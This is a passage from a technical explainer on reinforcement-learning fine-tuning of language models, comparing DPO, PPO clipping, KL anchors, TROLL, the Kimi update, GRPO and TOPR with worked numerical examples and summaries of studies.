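Only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt matters, so β log Z(x) cancels when the expression for r is substituted. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can compute. Let y_w be the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. The loss for one comparison is

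−log σ( β log( π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) ).

It is the usual loss for a reward model, with β log(π/π_ref) as the reward.

Adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes neither the comparisons between them nor the tilted policy, so the cancellation loses no information that the policy needs. DPO never compares responses to different prompts, so it avoids the problem that led roboticists to exponential weights and learned baselines.

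### One preference pair in numbers

Suppose a person prefers one of two responses, and β is 0.1. The table gives the natural logarithm of each response's probability at the start of training and in two possible later states.

| | log π(y_w) | log π(y_l) | β × difference in log-ratios | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, equal to the reference | −40 | −38 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Preferred up, rejected down | −37 | −45 | 1.0 | 0.313 |
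| Both down | −45 | −55 | 1.2 | 0.263 |

At the start, the rejected response is 7.4 times as probable as the preferred one. The model still assigns a 50% chance to the person's choice, because the implied reward depends only on the change in probability from the reference. In the second row, the preferred response has gained 3 nats and the rejected one has lost 7. Multiplying the difference of 10 by β gives an implied reward difference of 1 and a 73% chance of the person's choice.

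The gradient step raises log π(y_w) and lowers log π(y_l), and its size is proportional to the probability the model assigns to the wrong choice. This factor is 0.5 at the start and 0.27 in the second row, so pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this factor, the model's output could become degenerate.

The last row has the lowest loss, even though the preferred response has less than 1% of its original probability. This weakness arises because the loss only requires the rejected response's probability to fall by a larger factor, and does not control which responses gain the lost probability.

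### The same target, reached in two ways

With exact averages and enough data, weighted regression and DPO both produce the tilted policy. Weighted regression draws responses from the reference model and fits them with weights exp(r/β), so it needs a numerical reward for each one. DPO needs only comparisons between pairs of responses, and in theory the pairs can come from any source that covers all responses.

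With incomplete data, the two methods make different errors. Suppose B is missing from the data in the three-action example. Weighted regression then trains on As and Cs in their usual proportions, while DPO trains only on comparisons between A and C. With rewards of 1 for A and 4 for C, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that C wins 95% of these comparisons. The table assumes one adjustable score per action and a β of 2.

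| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Tilted policy | 0.264 | 0.262 | 0.474 |
| Weighted regression without B | 0.358 | 0 | 0.642 |
| DPO without B | 0.246 | 0.313 | 0.441 |

Both methods find the right ratio between A and C. Weighted regression gives B zero probability, because a likelihood fit gives no probability to anything absent from its training data. DPO slightly raises B's probability, which should fall. The DPO loss does not constrain B, so B's probability depends on how the optimizer happens to change the other scores.

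DPO also has a problem when all the labels agree. If C wins every recorded comparison, the loss keeps falling as the gap between C and A grows, and β no longer limits how far the policy moves. Weighted regression avoids this because its weights are fixed in advance and always imply a finite ratio.

The main practical difference is that DPO explicitly pushes down the probability of rejected responses, while weighted regression can reproduce bad responses along with good ones, as BitFlip showed for AWR. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) calls this downward push a negative gradient. Policy gradient methods also have one when they subtract a baseline, but reward-weighted regression and best-of-K selection do not.

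Tajwar and colleagues, four of whom also worked on DPO, compared the methods on a small artificial problem with ten-token responses and an exactly known reward. When no method could draw new samples, those with a negative gradient learned faster than reward-weighted regression and best-of-K selection. They attribute this to the direction of the divergence. A likelihood fit spreads probability across all high-reward responses, while methods with a negative gradient can move it quickly to a few of them. The speed helps most when the best responses are unlikely under the reference model. If the reference model already makes good responses likely, ordinary supervised methods can be enough.

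### DPO's results in 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The first task was to continue movie reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Over 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence from the reference model. It beat a version of PPO that trained directly on the true reward. Both methods have the same optimum, so the difference must come from how well each approached it.

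On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. DPO also did better when the same models summarized news articles, with a win rate of 36% compared with 26% for PPO. When people compared the two methods directly, they preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries in 54% of those comparisons when asked to value concision, but in only 47% when not.

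In the third task, a 2.8-billion-parameter model answered users' questions. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers beat the preferred answers in the dataset, and it did about as well as choosing the best of 128 samples with a reward model. The evidence about PPO is weak here, because the only PPO model available was no better than an untuned base model.

Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, which is filtered behavior cloning, barely improved the summaries. The experiments did not include regression with exponential weights, so they show that DPO outperforms imitation, but not that it outperforms weighted regression at a good temperature.

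### Where training on fixed pairs falls short

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion about PPO. They first proved that any policy PPO finds by fully optimizing a reward model fitted to the comparisons also minimizes DPO's loss, but that some policies that minimize DPO's loss cannot be found this way. In their counterexample, the reference policy gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and a third response zero, and the only comparison favors the first over the second. A policy that gives the first response a probability of 0.1, the second zero and the third 0.9 minimizes DPO's loss, but its KL penalty under RLHF's objective is infinite.

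Gradient training from that reference could not raise a probability from exactly zero, so the example shows only what the loss permits. In a more realistic experiment with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response that was not in the data from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO largely avoids this problem because it samples from its own policy and applies the KL penalty to whatever it generates, whereas DPO's β applies only to the responses in its dataset.

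The table shows results on larger tasks. The dialogue score comes from a separate reward model, and helpfulness is measured relative to a published model. The last column gives the share of programming-contest problems solved when the system may submit ten programs selected from 1,000. "DPO on new samples" means the model generates new responses, a reward model or test cases label them, and training repeats.

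| Method | Dialogue score | Safe responses | Helpfulness | Contest problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.532 | 52.1% | −2.12 | 15.2% |
| DPO | 0.611 | 95.8% | −2.86 | 0.0% |
| DPO on new samples | 0.678 | 99.9% | −2.96 | 3.2% |
| PPO | 0.718 | 99.5% | +1.69 | 22.4% |

DPO's safety rate rose from 55.4% to 95.8% after the researchers fine-tuned the reference model on safe responses from the same dataset and removed pairs in which both responses had the same safety label. On the contest problems, they used pairs of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset rather than programs the model had written, and the trained model often wrote meaningless code. DPO's loss can fall while both responses become less likely, which allows this kind of failure, although Xu and colleagues did not trace the cause.

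PPO also needed a careful setup. On introductory APPS problems, its first version lowered the success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalized advantages, larger batches and a slowly updated reference model raised it to 44.4%. With a less thorough setup, the study could have favored DPO. Poorly tuned PPO may also have contributed to DPO's lead in 2023.

Training DPO on new samples closed its gap with PPO in safety, but not in helpfulness or programming, even though test cases label programs almost perfectly. DPO on new samples did beat PPO on all three tasks in the DAR experiments, but PPO again seems to have worked poorly there. The ranking of the two methods therefore depends on the task and the implementation.

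The benefit of new samples is more consistent, but it also depends on the task. When Tajwar and colleagues trained language models to give very short responses, which were rare under the reference model, frequent new samples helped. They made little difference when the target was responses of typical length. Frequent new samples also helped reward-weighted regression and REINFORCE on a standard set of instructions. Tajwar and colleagues conclude that new samples and a negative gradient have complementary benefits, which supports combining DPO with new samples.

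Ziegler and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in 2019 when they varied how often people labeled new output. Labels on the current model's text made no clear difference for the cheerful or descriptive stories. For Reddit summaries, people preferred the model trained with such labels 64% of the time according to the paper's results table, or 71% according to its introduction. The model trained without those labels still learned from its own new samples, so this result concerns the accuracy of the reward model, which DPO cannot correct when it trains on fixed pairs.

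### Sampling from the tilted policy without training the model

The Bayesian reading also lets a developer sample from the tilted policy without changing the language model. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that outsiders can use but not retrain. The method starts several attempts at a task in parallel, and a smaller network, trained on earlier attempts, predicts how much more reward each current attempt will earn. At chosen steps, the method resamples the attempts with probabilities that grow exponentially with the reward so far plus the predicted remainder, so promising attempts tend to be copied and poor ones dropped. If the predictions are accurate, the result approaches the tilted policy as the number of attempts grows.

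Hwang and colleagues ran 15 attempts and kept the one with the highest reward, so their scores measure guided search rather than single draws from the tilted policy. The natural comparison is with the best of 15 independent attempts. With GPT-5.1, guidance raised the score from 0.519 to 0.543 on an online shopping task and from 0.533 to 0.597 on simulated science experiments, but lowered it from 0.889 to 0.790 on a crafting game. GPT-5.1 already played that game well, and the researchers suspect that the value network's training data had too little variety and that the network discarded good attempts.

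On the science task, a 3-billion-parameter model with 25 guided attempts scored higher than the same model after training with GRPO. The method avoids retraining the language model, but the model must make the extra attempts every time someone uses it.

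## Fixed and adaptive limits on how far a language model moves

Every KL limit or penalty measures divergence from a particular policy, its anchor. In REPS and MPO the anchor is the latest policy, so it moves with every update, while in RLHF it is the frozen reference model. The two kinds of anchor are easy to confuse because the formula for a single update is the same.

### Why a moving anchor sets no final limit

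Suppose training starts from a policy p₀, and each update tilts the latest policy at temperature β. Each update multiplies every action's probability by exp(r/β) and renormalizes, so after k updates,

p_k(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp( k r(y)/β ) = p₀(y) exp( r(y) / (β/k) ).

Applying k tilts at temperature β, each anchored to the previous policy, is equivalent to one tilt at temperature β/k from the starting policy. If the temperature changes between updates, the values of 1/β add up to that of the equivalent single tilt. This assumes exact fits and rewards that stay the same. As k grows, β/k approaches zero and the policy concentrates on the action with the highest reward.

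With a frozen anchor, the best policy is the frozen model tilted once at temperature β, however long training lasts. A method can also use both anchors, as DAR does. If α weights the penalty for moving away from the frozen model and β weights the penalty for moving away from the latest policy, repeated updates converge to the frozen model tilted at temperature α, and β affects only how fast they converge. The table shows the probability of C in the three-action example, with every penalty weight set to 2.

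| Updates | Moving anchor | Its KL from the start, in nats | Frozen anchor | Both anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.474 | 0.20 | 0.474 | 0.324 |
| 2 | 0.753 | 0.74 | 0.474 | 0.397 |
| 3 | 0.907 | 1.20 | 0.474 | 0.435 |
| 4 | 0.967 | 1.43 | 0.474 | 0.455 |

Two updates at β = 2 give C a probability of 0.753, the same as the earlier single update at β = 1. Limits in nats on separate updates also do not add up to a limit on the total movement. The first four REPS updates in the same example each moved the policy 0.1 nats, but together they moved it about 1.4 nats from the start. For small steps, the divergence grows with the square of the step size, so two equal steps in the same direction produce about four times the divergence of one.

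### Steering β toward a target

A fixed β has a practical drawback even with a frozen anchor. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences from the reference model, which made the runs hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted β during training:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2,

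new β = β (1 + 0.1 e).

If the target is 8 nats, a measured divergence of 8.8 raises β by 1%. A divergence of 16 raises it by only 2%, the largest change the rule allows, so doubling β takes at least 35 adjustments.

This rule works much like a downhill step on the dual function in REPS, which also raises β when the policy has moved too far. REPS solves for β before each update, while the controller adjusts β in small steps. The controller has the advantage of using the measured divergence of the trained network, whereas the REPS calculation describes an ideal target that the network may not reach.

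Ziegler and colleagues had already scaled the reward model's output to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under the original model. Scaling alone therefore did not determine how far training moved the model. For a given reward and β, the exact optimum has only one divergence from the original model, so the differences between seeds must have come from incomplete optimization or from differences between the learned reward models.

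Most later work kept β fixed. In DPO, β is a constant in the loss, and standard DPO training doesn't generate the responses a controller would need to measure the divergence.

### What PPO's clipping limits

PPO uses a moving anchor. Let ρ be a token's probability under the policy in training divided by its probability under the policy that generated it, and let A be the token's advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

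min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ),

where clip replaces a ratio outside the interval with the nearest end of the interval. With the common setting ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20%. A token with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. Nothing pulls the token back, and updates to other tokens can still carry it further. The anchor also moves after each batch. A token that gains the full 20% every time would rise from 1% to over 50% in 22 batches.

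*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how clipping relates to a true divergence. The total variation distance between two policies is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, which equals half the average of |ρ − 1| over tokens drawn from the old policy. PPO checks |ρ − 1| for one sampled token at a time, which is a very noisy estimate of that average. The table applies the check to two of the paper's examples and adds the KL divergence, assuming that all other tokens keep their relative probabilities.

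| Change in probability | Ratio ρ | Inside PPO's interval? | KL(π_new‖π_old), in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | No | 0.036 |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | Yes | 0.43 |

PPO would stop the first change long before it was complete but allow the second, which has about twelve times the divergence. This was less of a problem in robot control and games with few actions than it is in language models, which have vocabularies of 100,000 tokens or more, most of them very unlikely at any given point.

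Qi and colleagues' method, DPPO, replaced the ratio check with a limit on the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. To test stability, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 math problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. Methods with no limit collapsed even at very small learning rates, while DPPO came close to a perfect score.

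The test also showed that the exact choice of moving anchor matters. Language-model training usually generates responses with one piece of software and computes gradients with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities even with identical parameters. Some systems recompute the old probabilities with the training software and measure the limit from those. When Qi and colleagues did this with DPPO, training collapsed. Training stayed stable when they used the probabilities the generation software had assigned as it produced the responses. This also removes the need to recompute, which can save about a quarter of the training compute.

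Qi and colleagues stabilized a method that had no other limit on how far the model could move. They blocked updates that would lower the probability of a token in a below-average response by more than 0.5. These updates, which had caused the instability, made up at most 0.5% of the total.

### Kimi k1.5 and the tilted policy as a regression target

Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5, a language model from January 2025, uses an update much closer to REPS. It is a form of policy mirror descent, which maximizes the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the latest policy. The solution is again the tilted policy, whose logarithm gives

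log( π_new(y|x) / π_old(y|x) ) = r(x, y)/β − log Z(x).

Weighted regression would fit this policy by giving each sampled response a weight of exp(r/β). The Kimi method instead treats the right-hand side as a number to predict and minimizes a squared error. Z(x) is hard to estimate from a few responses, so the method replaces β log Z(x) with the mean reward r̄ of the responses to the same prompt. The loss is the average of

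½ ( log( π(y|x) / π_old(y|x) ) − (r(x, y) − r̄)/β )².

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, worked out what this substitution does. It is accurate when β is large. Otherwise r̄ is too small, by Jensen's inequality, and the regression targets correspond to probabilities that sum to more than 1. No policy can meet them all, so the fit has to compromise. Xu and colleagues proved that the compromise is the exact solution of a different problem, with a second penalty proportional to the χ² divergence,

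Σ π_old(y) ( π(y)/π_old(y) − 1 )².

This penalty grows much faster than the KL divergence when a response becomes many times more likely. In the three-action example with β = 2, the exact tilt gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.264, 0.262 and 0.474. The Kimi update gives 0.294, 0.278 and 0.428, which moves the policy 0.15 nats instead of 0.20.

The difference is larger when correct answers are rare. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and β is 0.1. For a problem the model solves 5% of the time, an exact tilt would raise the success rate to 99.9% in one update, while the Kimi update raises it to 57%. For a problem the model solves half the time, the Kimi update raises it to 99.7%. The Kimi update therefore takes smaller steps on hard problems, although β is the same for every prompt.

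This caution is useful because a small sample gives little information about a hard problem. Eight responses to the 5% problem have a 66% chance of containing no correct answer. The sample estimate of log Z is then 0, while the true value is 7.0. The Kimi method instead uses r̄/β, which is also estimated as 0 but has a true value of only 0.5. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on mathematical reasoning, the Kimi update was stable and efficient and outperformed GRPO.

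Like the tilts in REPS, these updates accumulate. Each round applies the χ² penalty relative to the latest model, so the penalty slows training but doesn't limit how far the model can eventually move from the starting model.

### Dropping the frozen reference

DPPO and the Kimi update, as Xu and colleagues analyze it, do not penalize a model for moving away from a frozen model. GRPO originally included such a penalty, but DAPO, an open training recipe from 2025, removed it on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started.

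Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty in 2019. One was that a learned reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. This reason mostly no longer applies when a program checks the answers, because a comparison with a stored answer remains valid however unusual the response is. The other two reasons, keeping the output varied and keeping the text coherent, still apply because the program usually checks only the final answer.

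With a 0/1 reward, a tilt at temperature β multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β). If a frozen anchor solves a problem 5% of the time, the tilt can raise that to only 12.5% at β = 1, but to 99.9% at β = 0.1, so in principle a light penalty hardly restricts success. In practice, training changes much more than whether answers are correct. An average divergence of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over a response of 5,000 tokens. At β = 0.1, the penalty is then 0.5, half the reward for a correct answer. The penalty is therefore largest for long reasoning, where this kind of training is most common. Removing it also saves the compute needed to run the frozen model.

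Without the penalty, the k-tilts result applies in full. Clipping or a per-update KL limit can keep each step small, but the model can keep drifting until training ends or the rewards stop providing a signal.

### TROLL and the return of the explicit trust region

The clearest attempt to bring an explicit KL limit to language models is *TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025). One of its authors, Gerhard Neumann, had worked on advantage-weighted regression with Jan Peters in 2009. TROLL keeps the policy gradient and replaces only PPO's clipping. For each token position, it takes the distribution π̃ that the updated network proposes and finds the distribution q that minimizes

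KL(q‖π̃), subject to KL(q‖π_old) ≤ ε.

If π̃ is already within the limit, q equals π̃. Otherwise, Lagrange multipliers give

q ∝ π_old^(η/(η+1)) · π̃^(1/(η+1)),

a blend of the two distributions. The multiplier η is the solution of a dual problem in one variable, as in REPS. The blend is in fact a tilted policy. Rewriting it as

q ∝ π_old exp( log(π̃/π_old) / (η + 1) )

shows that log(π̃/π_old) takes the place of the reward and η + 1 is the temperature. Suppose an update has moved the three-action policy to the β = 1 tilt, 0.74 nats away, and the limit is 0.1 nats. TROLL then computes η = 1.81, which gives the same probabilities of 0.331, 0.284 and 0.385 that REPS reached at a temperature of 2.81.

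The training objective uses the projected distribution q in place of the network's own output. Gradients pass through the calculation of q, so a token outside the limit still contributes a gradient, whereas clipping would set it to zero. The projection changes only the distribution in the objective, so a second term pulls the network's output toward q. Without this term, the network could stay outside the limit.

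Computing q over all 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary of Qwen3, a family of open models, would take too much memory. Becker and colleagues keep at most 64 tokens per position, and only five to ten on average, which is enough to cover 99.999% of the probability in most cases. Typically, little more than 0.1% of positions need the projection, about the same share that clipping affects. For a model with 4 billion parameters, TROLL added 9% to the running time and 5% to memory use, and the relative overhead falls as models get larger.

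Becker and colleagues set ε to 0.05 nats and trained models with up to 14 billion parameters on math and programming. They combined TROLL with PPO, GRPO and three other algorithms that normally use clipping. The table gives success rates for Qwen3-8B after training on about 17,000 math problems.

| Algorithm | Held-out problems, clipping | Held-out problems, TROLL | Seven other math tests, clipping | Seven other math tests, TROLL |
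|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.0% | 69.1% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| Dr. GRPO | 65.3% | 67.4% | 54.9% | 54.6% |
| PPO | 60.2% | 71.5% | 50.8% | 59.1% |
| GSPO | 0.0% | 70.6% | 0.0% | 58.0% |
| REINFORCE++ | 62.6% | 72.8% | 52.0% | 57.8% |

GSPO with clipping diverged during training. On programming tasks, TROLL improved GRPO by 7 to 18 percentage points, depending on model size. Results varied more across individual tests. With GRPO, TROLL raised Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2024, a hard competition, from 43.9% to 54.7%, but lowered its score on the easier MATH problems from 88.9% to 81.2%.

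The limit mattered, but it did not need to be exact. A limit of 0.01 nats slowed learning but eventually gave similar results, while 0.25 nats gave worse ones. TROLL also worked better with older data than clipping did. Increasing the data per round from 256 responses to 2,048 steadily reduced performance with clipping, but not with TROLL. Models trained with TROLL kept more randomness in their output.

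These results show that a KL limit can work better than clipping. It is less clear how much the computed multiplier contributes, because TROLL also preserves gradients that clipping discards, and Becker and colleagues did not compare TROLL with a fixed-coefficient KL penalty. They also tested only mathematics and programming, so they would not have detected a loss of other abilities.

### Cheaper limits in 2026

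Several later methods aim for a similar limit without solving an optimization problem for each token. *BandPO* (2026) converts a divergence limit into a clipping interval that depends on the token's probability. For example, a KL limit of 0.05 nats would let a token with a probability of 0.0001 become about 129 times as likely, but a token at 0.99 could fall only to about 0.945. *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026) proposes another approximate KL limit that takes little computation. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (Luo, Han and colleagues, 2026) limits the variance of the ratio ρ. Under the old policy, this variance is the χ² divergence, which the Kimi update penalizes implicitly.

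The most informative follow-up for the question of temperature is *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Its method, DRPO, maximizes for each token

ρA − ( |A| / (2δ) ) π_old (ρ − 1)².

Setting the derivative with respect to ρ to zero gives π_new − π_old = δ for a positive advantage and −δ for a negative one. The size of the advantage cancels out, so multiplying all rewards by ten does not change the limit, just as it would not with a computed temperature. Without the factor |A| in the penalty, the optimal change would be Aδ, so ten times the advantage would allow ten times the change. When Yao and colleagues removed the factor in two settings, performance fell and training became unstable in both.

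DRPO matched or beat the best alternative in all six main experiments, which used models with up to 35 billion parameters. The alternatives did not include TROLL. Training with no limit did well in some settings but lost performance in three of the six. In one of those three, accuracy on competition problems fell from 25% to 17%.

### Whether normalized rewards can replace a computed temperature

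No experiment described above compares computed and fixed temperatures in a language model with everything else held equal, so any loss from fixing the temperature is unknown. The mathematics suggests that normalizing the rewards often has much the same effect as computing the temperature. For small steps, REPS computes a temperature of about σ/√(2ε), where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Dividing the rewards by σ and fixing the temperature at 1/√(2ε) gives the same update. For a limit of 0.1 nats, the fixed temperature is 2.24, which moves the policy by 0.12 nats in the three-action example, close to the intended distance.

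The approximation breaks down when success is rare. The table compares the two rules for exact updates on problems with a 0/1 reward.

| Success rate before | After, normalized rewards at 2.24 | KL divergence, in nats | After, computed limit of 0.1 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47% | 1.50 | 8% |
| 5% | 29% | 0.30 | 17% |
| 50% | 71% | 0.09 | 72% |
| 95% | 99% | 0.03 | 100% |

Normalization works well for a problem solved half the time. On a problem solved 1% of the time, it overshoots the limit by a factor of 15, because σ is so small that a correct answer gets a normalized advantage of about 10. Small samples reduce much of this effect, since no normalized advantage among eight responses can exceed 2.65, whatever the true success rate. Clipping restrains the update further. The overshoot would be more serious with hundreds of responses per prompt.

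The DRPO experiment supports making the limit independent of the scale of the rewards, and it shows that a simple scaling factor is enough to do this. But in the oldest evidence from language models, Ziegler and colleagues normalized their rewards and still found that equal values of β led to different distances. They could correct this only by measuring the distance during training.

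## Learning from failed answers and from old data

Limiting each update controls how far a model moves but does not change what it can learn from its data. Weighted regression has two weaknesses in how it learns from data, and both reappeared when researchers applied it to language models. Its weights are never negative, so it learns little from failed answers. It also learns less accurately from a fixed set of answers as the model moves further from the policy that generated them.

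### What nonnegative weights miss

A correctness filter gives a failed answer a weight of 0, and AWR gives it exp(advantage/β), which is small but positive. Neither weight pushes the answer's probability down directly, but with fresh samples, answers with below-average weights become less likely anyway. Signed weights of 1 for correct answers and −1 for failed ones equal twice the filter's weights minus 1, so both methods' first gradient steps point in the same direction on average. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) treats filtering with RAFT as a form of REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0.

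This equivalence fails in small batches, which may contain no correct answers for the filter to train on. It also fails after the first step on a batch, and this difference is more fundamental because the signed objective has no best solution, while the filter's objective is best solved by matching the distribution of the correct answers.

### Why a weight of −1 has no stopping point

Let μ be the policy that wrote the data and π the policy in training. With rewards of 1 and −1, the signed objective is

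Σ μ(y) log π(y) over correct answers − Σ μ(y) log π(y) over failed answers.

As the probability of any failed answer approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the objective rises without limit.

In the three-action example, suppose the rewards for A, B and C are −1, 0 and 1, and each action has its own adjustable score. The gradient on A's score starts at −0.35. If training continues on the old data, the gradient moves to −0.5 as A's probability approaches zero. If training uses fresh samples from the policy, the gradient shrinks to zero because the policy no longer produces A.

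The endless push does no harm in this small problem, where C ends up with all the probability. But in a language model, answers share parameters, and wrong solutions use much of the same wording as right ones. Le Roux and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on GSM8K solutions that it had generated in advance. With signed REINFORCE, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, and by the end of training most of the model's solutions were degenerate.

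A failed answer also gives no information about which alternative is better. If the data contain only failures of A, the gradient raises the scores of B and C in proportion to their current probabilities. B, which was already more probable than C, then moves further ahead, although C has the higher reward.

Shifting the rewards does not solve the problem. Le Roux and colleagues show that subtracting a baseline c from every reward adds −c KL(μ‖π) to the loss, so a negative baseline pulls the policy back toward its data. To guarantee stability, the baseline generally has to be as low as the lowest reward. With rewards of 1 and −1, the weights then become 2 and 0, so the failed answers are filtered out again.

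### GRPO's group-mean baseline

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-R1, obtains signed weights without the value network that AWR and PPO need. It samples several answers to each prompt and gives answer i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

The table shows the advantages for groups of eight.

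| Correct answers | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each failed answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

In GRPO, the positive and negative advantages in a group always sum to zero. For n answers with a success rate of J, the positive advantages total n√(J(1 − J)), which is largest when J is 50%. In the earlier comparison of a problem solved 90% of the time with one solved 5% of the time, the hard problem supplied 5% of the filter's training data, but it supplies 42% of the positive weight under GRPO.

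GRPO avoids the endless push by multiplying the advantage by PPO's probability ratio ρ, which cannot fall below zero, and by keeping PPO's clipping. If a token from a failed answer has an advantage of −1, its contribution to the objective can rise only from −1 to −0.8, however unlikely the token becomes. But each batch soon stops contributing to the gradient, so training needs new samples.

### Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE

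Le Roux and colleagues wanted to learn more from each batch. Their method, Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), gives every correct answer a weight of 1. A failed answer gets a weight of −ρ, or −1 if ρ exceeds 1, where ρ is now the probability of the whole answer under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it.

| Method | Correct, ρ = 0.1 | Correct, ρ = 10 | Failed, ρ = 0.1 | Failed, ρ = 10 |
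|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed signed weights | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Importance sampling | 0.1 | 10 | −0.1 | −10 |
| Truncated importance sampling | 0.1 | 1 | −0.1 | −1 |
| TOPR | 1 | 1 | −0.1 | −1 |

Importance sampling gives the correct gradient on average, but its weights can become enormous because ρ is a product over all the tokens in an answer. Truncation limits the weights, but a correct answer that has become unlikely still has a tiny weight, so the model is slow to recover it. TOPR removes this problem for correct answers. It pushes the model away from a failed answer less strongly as that answer becomes less likely, and Le Roux and colleagues proved that the objective has an upper limit only if the weight on failed answers can shrink to zero.

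On the GSM8K data, PPO made little progress because most answers soon fell outside its clipping interval. DPO did better but ended well below TOPR. When TOPR trained on only the correct answers, it remained stable but was much less accurate. Training on the incorrect answers as well helped mainly by reducing the number of test questions that the model rarely or never answered correctly.

Truncation mattered less than the theory suggests. Ordinary importance sampling did as well as TOPR under default settings, which also limited the size of each gradient. When the researchers relaxed that limit and raised the share of failures to 60%, bad solutions from importance sampling rose from 12% before training to 31% by the end, while TOPR still improved on the base model.

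The balance between successes and failures had a large effect. If a share p of the answers is correct, a baseline c gives correct answers the weight 1 − c and failed ones 1 + c, before any adjustment for ρ. The correct answers' share of the total weight is then

p(1 − c) / ( p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 + c) ).

Subtracting the mean reward, as GRPO does within each group, always makes this share 50%. When half the answers are correct, a baseline of 0.7 makes it 15%. Le Roux and colleagues got the best accuracy on GSM8K and MATH with a share of about 10% to 20%, and accuracy on GSM8K fell markedly when the share exceeded 50%. They trained on old data, so this result may not apply to GRPO's fresh samples.

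TOPR also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge solutions to MATH problems. The model's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 70.9%, largely because the share of unreadable verdicts fell from 34.2% to 0.9%.

### Signed weights in an expectation-maximization method

*An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* starts with positive weights and makes some of them negative at the end. Its algorithm, EM Policy Gradient, standardizes the rewards in a mini-batch and maps them to weights between 0 and 1 with the function σ. If a quarter of the answers are correct, correct answers get a weight of 0.85 and failed ones get 0.36. The algorithm then subtracts the mini-batch average from each weight, which leaves 0.37 and −0.12. The paper's guarantee that the mean reward never falls requires positive rewards, so it does not cover this last step.

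Unlike GRPO, EM Policy Gradient uses neither probability ratios nor clipping. If it trained on a fixed batch, answers with negative weights would keep becoming less likely without limit, so it needs new answers in every round. A KL penalty also helped with the largest model. EM Policy Gradient computes its baseline over a whole mini-batch, while GRPO uses only the answers to one prompt. If every answer to a hard prompt fails, GRPO therefore learns nothing from that prompt, while EM Policy Gradient usually makes all those answers less likely.

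The paper compares EM Policy Gradient with GRPO using four Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K and a set of harder MATH problems. In six of the eight comparisons, the two methods scored within 2.1 percentage points of each other, and EM Policy Gradient led in five of these. In the other two, both with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, EM Policy Gradient led by 79.4% to 75.5% on MATH and by 91.8% to 0.4% on GSM8K, where GRPO failed to learn. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, trained the same base model successfully with GRPO on other math problems, so the settings of that run probably caused the failure. The results support EM Policy Gradient as a simpler alternative to GRPO but do not show that it is better.

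### Extending MPO to rejected answers

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, found a way to derive the negative weights from expectation-maximization itself. An earlier version of the paper had the title *Preference Optimization as Probabilistic Inference*. Let p be the old policy and f(y) the probability that answer y fails. The probability of success is 1 − f(y), so the M-step maximizes

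Σ p(y) (1 − f(y)) log π(y) = Σ p(y) log π(y) − Σ p(y) f(y) log π(y).

The first sum on the right is −KL(p‖π) plus a constant. If F is the old policy's overall failure rate, dividing by F turns the objective into

−(average of log π(y) over failed answers) − (1/F) KL(p‖π).

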